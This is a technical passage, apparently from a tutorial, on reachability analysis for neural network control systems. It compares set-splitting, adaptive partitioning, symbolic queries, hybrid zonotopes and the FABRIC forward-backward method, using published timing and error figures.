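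Reach-LP computes the next set by solving linear programs that find the largest and smallest values of linear functions over the current set. To get tighter results, Everett and colleagues split the initial set into 16 cells, ran Reach-LP on each for all five steps, and took the union of the results. The union is sound because every starting state lies in at least one cell.

### Why smaller cells give tighter bounds

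Splitting a set into smaller cells reduces error partly because it narrows the input ranges of the network's ReLU neurons. The straight line that bounds a ReLU neuron from above is up to 0.5 too high for inputs between −1 and 1, but at most 0.125 too high for inputs between −0.25 and 0.25. Narrower ranges are also less likely to contain zero, and a neuron whose range does not contain zero is linear over that range and adds no error.

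The motion also causes error, even without a controller. Suppose u is zero and the object starts in the square where p and v both run from 0 to 1. Since faster objects move further, the square becomes a slanted parallelogram, but its area remains 1. A tool that encloses the set in a new box at every step gets an area of 2 after one step and 6 after five. If it first cuts the square into a four-by-four grid and follows each cell separately, the union has an area of 1.25 after one step and 2.25 after five, so the excess over the true area is a quarter as large.

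In this example, only the cuts in velocity reduce the error. Four strips, each covering the full range of positions, would give the same result as the 16 cells in a quarter of the time. A uniform grid therefore wastes computation when only some of the cuts help.

### Results and published versions

Everett and colleagues compared Reach-LP with Reach-SDP, an earlier tool that bounds the network by semidefinite programming, a more precise but slower kind of optimisation. Their error measure divides the area of the computed set by the area of the smallest box around simulated states and subtracts 1. The conference paper gives these results:

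| Method | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 9.87 | 19.87 |
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 | 206 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 | 19.35 |

With 16 cells each, Reach-LP and Reach-SDP had almost the same error, but Reach-LP was 35 times as fast. Reach-LP with 16 cells had about a tenth of the error of unsplit Reach-SDP and took half the time. The smaller error therefore comes from splitting, and the speed comes from Reach-LP's simpler bounds. Of the four configurations, only Reach-LP without splitting could not complete the proof.

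Other versions of the work give different ratios. According to a figure caption in the conference paper, Reach-LP with 16 cells was ten times as fast and twice as tight as Reach-SDP, but this does not match the table above the caption. In the extended journal version, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) report a fivefold reduction in error and a 150-fold reduction in computing time. The tutorial's table is closer to the journal ratios, with 0.263 seconds and an error of 34 for Reach-LP with 16 cells, compared with 42.57 seconds and 207 for Reach-SDP.

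The journal version replaces the linear program with a formula when the set is a box, which explains much of the extra speed. It also enforces the acceleration limits by adding two ReLU layers to the network. These layers need their own bounds, which may be why the error rose from about 20 to 34.

### The cost in higher dimensions

A uniform grid with four intervals per variable has 4ⁿ cells for n variables. This gives 16 cells for the double integrator, 4,096 for a system with six variables and almost 17 million for one with twelve. Even splitting each variable's range in two produces 2ⁿ cells.

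Everett and colleagues also applied Reach-LP to a quadrotor with six state variables. Computing 12 steps without splitting took 4.89 seconds. At this rate, 4,096 cells would take about five and a half hours on one processor. Everett and colleagues therefore recommend splitting mainly for systems with few variables, or for large systems in which only a few variables are uncertain.

The journal version also describes a method for choosing which cells to split. It runs simulations from random starting states, finds the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states, and cuts that cell in half. It repeats this until it reaches a limit, such as a maximum computing time.

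### Splitting where and when the sets expand

In *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) decide whether to split each box based on how fast it is growing. Their tool, ReachMM-CG, can split a box at any control step, whereas the uniform grid splits only the initial set.

The user sets a maximum width for each variable. At the start of a control step, the tool follows a box for a fraction γ of the step and measures C, the ratio of its new width to its old one. It then estimates the width at the end of the step as C^(1/γ) times the original width. If this estimate exceeds the maximum, the tool returns to the start of the step and cuts the box in half along each of the n variables, which gives 2ⁿ smaller boxes.

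For example, suppose a box is 0.08 wide, the maximum is 0.1 and γ is 0.1. If the box grows by 2% in the first tenth of the step, its estimated final width is 1.02¹⁰ · 0.08, or about 0.098, and the tool leaves it whole. If it grows by 3%, the estimate is about 0.108, so the tool splits it.

Running the network verifier usually takes most of the time, so the tool limits splitting and verifier calls separately. With two variables, a limit of six levels of splitting allows up to 4⁶ = 4,096 boxes. If the limit for the verifier is two levels, the tool calls it for at most 16 boxes per step. Smaller boxes inside these 16 reuse the linear bounds of the box that contains them, which is sound because those bounds hold everywhere in that box. At the next control step, the tool draws a new box around each group of small boxes and calls the verifier for it. The tool uses this new box only to bound the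 network and continues to follow the small boxes separately.

Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a limit on the error that explains this division. For a system without disturbances, and with a controller that acts continuously, the error at time t is at most

e^(ct)·w + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c)·ℓ·δ

where w is the initial width, c the rate at which the boxes expand, ℓ the sensitivity of the motion to the control input, and δ the error of the network verifier. Splitting a box reduces w, while calling the verifier on smaller boxes reduces δ. If c is negative, the boxes contract and the first term shrinks towards zero, so there is less need to split them.

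The double integrator tests started with positions between 2.5 and 3 and velocities between −0.25 and 0.25, and used a slightly larger network. The table shows the time and the area of the final set for two settings of each method.

| Method | Faster setting: time (s) | Area | Tighter setting: time (s) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachMM-CG | 0.079 | 0.10 | 0.833 | 0.0075 |
| ReachMM, uniform grid | 0.259 | 0.15 | 1.466 | 0.0090 |
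| Reach-LP, uniform grid (4 or 16 cells) | 0.212 | 0.15 | 3.149 | 0.010 |
| Reach-LP, simulation-guided | 0.913 | 0.53 | 2.164 | 0.088 |

At the tighter setting, ReachMM-CG produced a set 25% smaller than that of Reach-LP with 16 cells, in about a quarter of the time. Comparing it with ReachMM is a better test of adaptive splitting because both use the same underlying bounds. ReachMM-CG took 43% less time than ReachMM and produced a set with 17% less area. Adaptive splitting did not always help: Reach-LP took more than four times as long with the simulation-guided method as with a uniform grid of four cells, and produced a larger set.

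The gains were smaller for a vehicle with four state variables. With two levels of splitting and two levels of verifier calls, ReachMM-CG took 3.3 seconds instead of 4.3 and reduced the final volume by only 2%. Raising the maximum width from 0.2 to 0.25 cut the time to 2.6 seconds but made the volume 23% larger than with the uniform grid. Verifier calls mattered more here. Allowing them on two levels instead of one raised the time from 1.6 to 3.3 seconds and halved the volume.

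### Choosing when to draw a box

A tool can also reduce error by drawing boxes less often, without creating more sets. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of query. A concrete query starts from the box at step t and computes the box at step t + 1. A symbolic query computes the box several steps later, using one copy of the system's equations for each step. The states in between remain variables in the same optimisation problem, so the tool does not have to enclose them in a box. For Moore's rotating square, a symbolic query that covers two 45-degree turns therefore returns a box of the original size.

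The disadvantage is the size of the optimisation problem. OVERT bounds the plant's curved functions with straight pieces and uses a yes-or-no variable to represent whether each ReLU neuron is active. A controller with 100 neurons may need 100 of these variables for one step and 500 for five. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sidrane and colleagues therefore mixed the two kinds of query and chose the lengths of the symbolic ones by hand.

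Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, automate this choice. The user sets a time budget, and the algorithm runs symbolic queries from the initial set over one step, then two, then three, and so on. After each query, it estimates the time per step. If this estimate times the total number of steps is less than the remaining budget, it tries a longer query. Otherwise, it covers the remaining steps in jumps of roughly the longest length it has reached, each starting from the box at the end of the previous one.

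Suppose the task has 20 steps and a four-step query takes 32 seconds, which leaves 290 seconds. At 8 seconds per step, the estimate for all 20 steps is 160 seconds, so the algorithm tries a five-step query. If this takes 60 seconds, the estimate rises to 240 seconds, but only 230 remain. The algorithm therefore covers the last 15 steps in three jumps of five.

Sidrane and Tumova tested the algorithm on a pendulum, TORA and a car with two different controllers. They measured error as the total volume of the computed sets divided by the total volume of boxes around a million simulated states, so a perfect result would be about 1. The table gives the results for the car.

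| Method | 100 neurons: time (s) | Error | 200 neurons: time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete queries only | 10.3 | 37.7 | 11.1 | 37.9 |
| Hand-tuned mixture | 400 | 4.90 | 378 | 5.29 |
| TTT | 117 | 3.89 | 131 | 4.43 |

TTT took 71% and 65% less time than the hand-tuned mixture on the two car problems. It took 21% less on the pendulum and 24% less on TORA, at similar or lower error. The paper reports these savings as 20–70%. However, Sidrane and Tumova ran the algorithm with several budgets and picked runs that matched the hand-tuned error in less time, so a user who must choose one budget in advance may save less. A larger budget usually reduced the error, but not always.

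Ending a symbolic query has the same effect as a box reset in Verisig 2.0, but the methods draw the box for different reasons. Verisig draws it when the remainder has become too large, greedy merging when the box would allow it to delete a branch, and TTT when a longer query would take too much time. In Verisig, waiting too long to reset can also increase the error. With unlimited computation time, however, TTT would never start from an intermediate box, and Sidrane and Tumova show that avoiding these boxes gives the tightest sets their method can produce.

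### Many pieces in one set

Splitting normally requires the tool to store and track each piece separately. A hybrid zonotope can hold many pieces in a single set. It has the generators of an ordinary zonotope, plus generators whose factors can only be −1 or 1, and it may include linear equations that link the factors.

For example, let β lie between −1 and 1 and let b be either −1 or 1. The expression

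2 + 0.5β + 1.5b

covers the range from 0 to 1 when b = −1 and the range from 3 to 4 when b = 1. A join of these two ranges into one interval would also include everything between 1 and 3. With k binary factors, a hybrid zonotope can hold up to 2ᵏ pieces.

Hybrid zonotopes suit ReLU networks because each neuron has two linear cases. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2022) use them to compute exact reachable sets. They check safety by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The system avoids the unsafe region if and only if this program gives the required answer, so over-approximation error cannot make the proof fail.

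The number of cases is still exponential, but the method leaves them to the solver. If all ten neurons of the double integrator's controller could switch at every step, the set would have 50 binary factors after five steps and could represent up to 2⁵⁰ pieces. Zhang and Xu therefore include ways to simplify the sets with some loss of accuracy.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) develops this trade-off further. Its method uses optimisation to reduce the network, then propagates hybrid zonotopes through it according to its activation patterns (which neurons are active). A neuron that is active for every state in the set, or for none, needs no binary factor. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) also combines hybrid zonotopes with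 network reduction, but for convolutional networks, the type that estimates the car's position in the Mountain Car study.

Hybrid zonotopes can also represent backward reachable sets, which contain the states that lead to a given target. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) computes these sets exactly, one step at a time. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) computes over-approximations for nonlinear plants.

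### Working from both ends

Forward sets tend to be least precise at the end of a run, after error has accumulated over many steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) introduces FABRIC, which reduces the number of forward steps. It computes forward sets from the initial states for most of the run and backward sets from the target for the rest.

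To prove safety, FABRIC computes outer sets, which contain every state that might lead to a bad state in the remaining steps. The forward sets must not touch the bad states, and the last forward set must not overlap any of the outer sets. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the tool needs an inner set, which contains only states that are certain to lead to the goal. The last forward set must lie entirely inside this inner set. An over-approximation would be unsound here because it could include states that miss the goal.

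FABRIC limits the growth of the forward sets by mixing symbolic and concrete queries. For a unicycle model with 50 steps, it computes the first 47 forwards, in four runs of ten steps and one of seven, and the last three backwards.

The outer sets need a different remedy because the tool must initially allow for earlier states anywhere in the system's operating range. Bounds on the network and the plant over such a large range are loose. The tool therefore computes a first outer set, uses it as the new range and repeats the computation with tighter bounds. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round reduces the set's volume by less than about 1%.

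In a test with five backward steps for a rigid aircraft with six state variables, this refinement reduced the volume of the outer set from 25,700 to 125 but increased the computation time from 78–146 seconds to 627–1,166 seconds. For the unicycle, the volume fell from 151 to about 41.

The most successful method for finding an inner set samples states from the outer set and keeps those that certainly reach the target. It then fits a large box among them and accepts the box only if a sound forward computation shows that every state in the box reaches the target.

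Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with their forward method alone, using controllers of three sizes for each system. The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controllers. A single forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC checks them separately.

| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
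| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

For the unicycle, FABRIC proved each property more than seven times as fast as the forward method with the largest controller, and more than four times as fast with the smaller ones. It was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast when both properties had to be proved. On TORA, the forward method was so fast that the backward computation only added time. For the aircraft, FABRIC proved safety about 1.7 times as fast but took longer to prove that the system reaches its goal, and checking both properties took up to twice as long as with the forward method.

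The unicycle result suggests that the last steps of a forward run can take most of its time. If the first 47 steps took the same time in both methods, the last three took at least three quarters of the forward method's time. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand for each system and left an automatic choice to future work.
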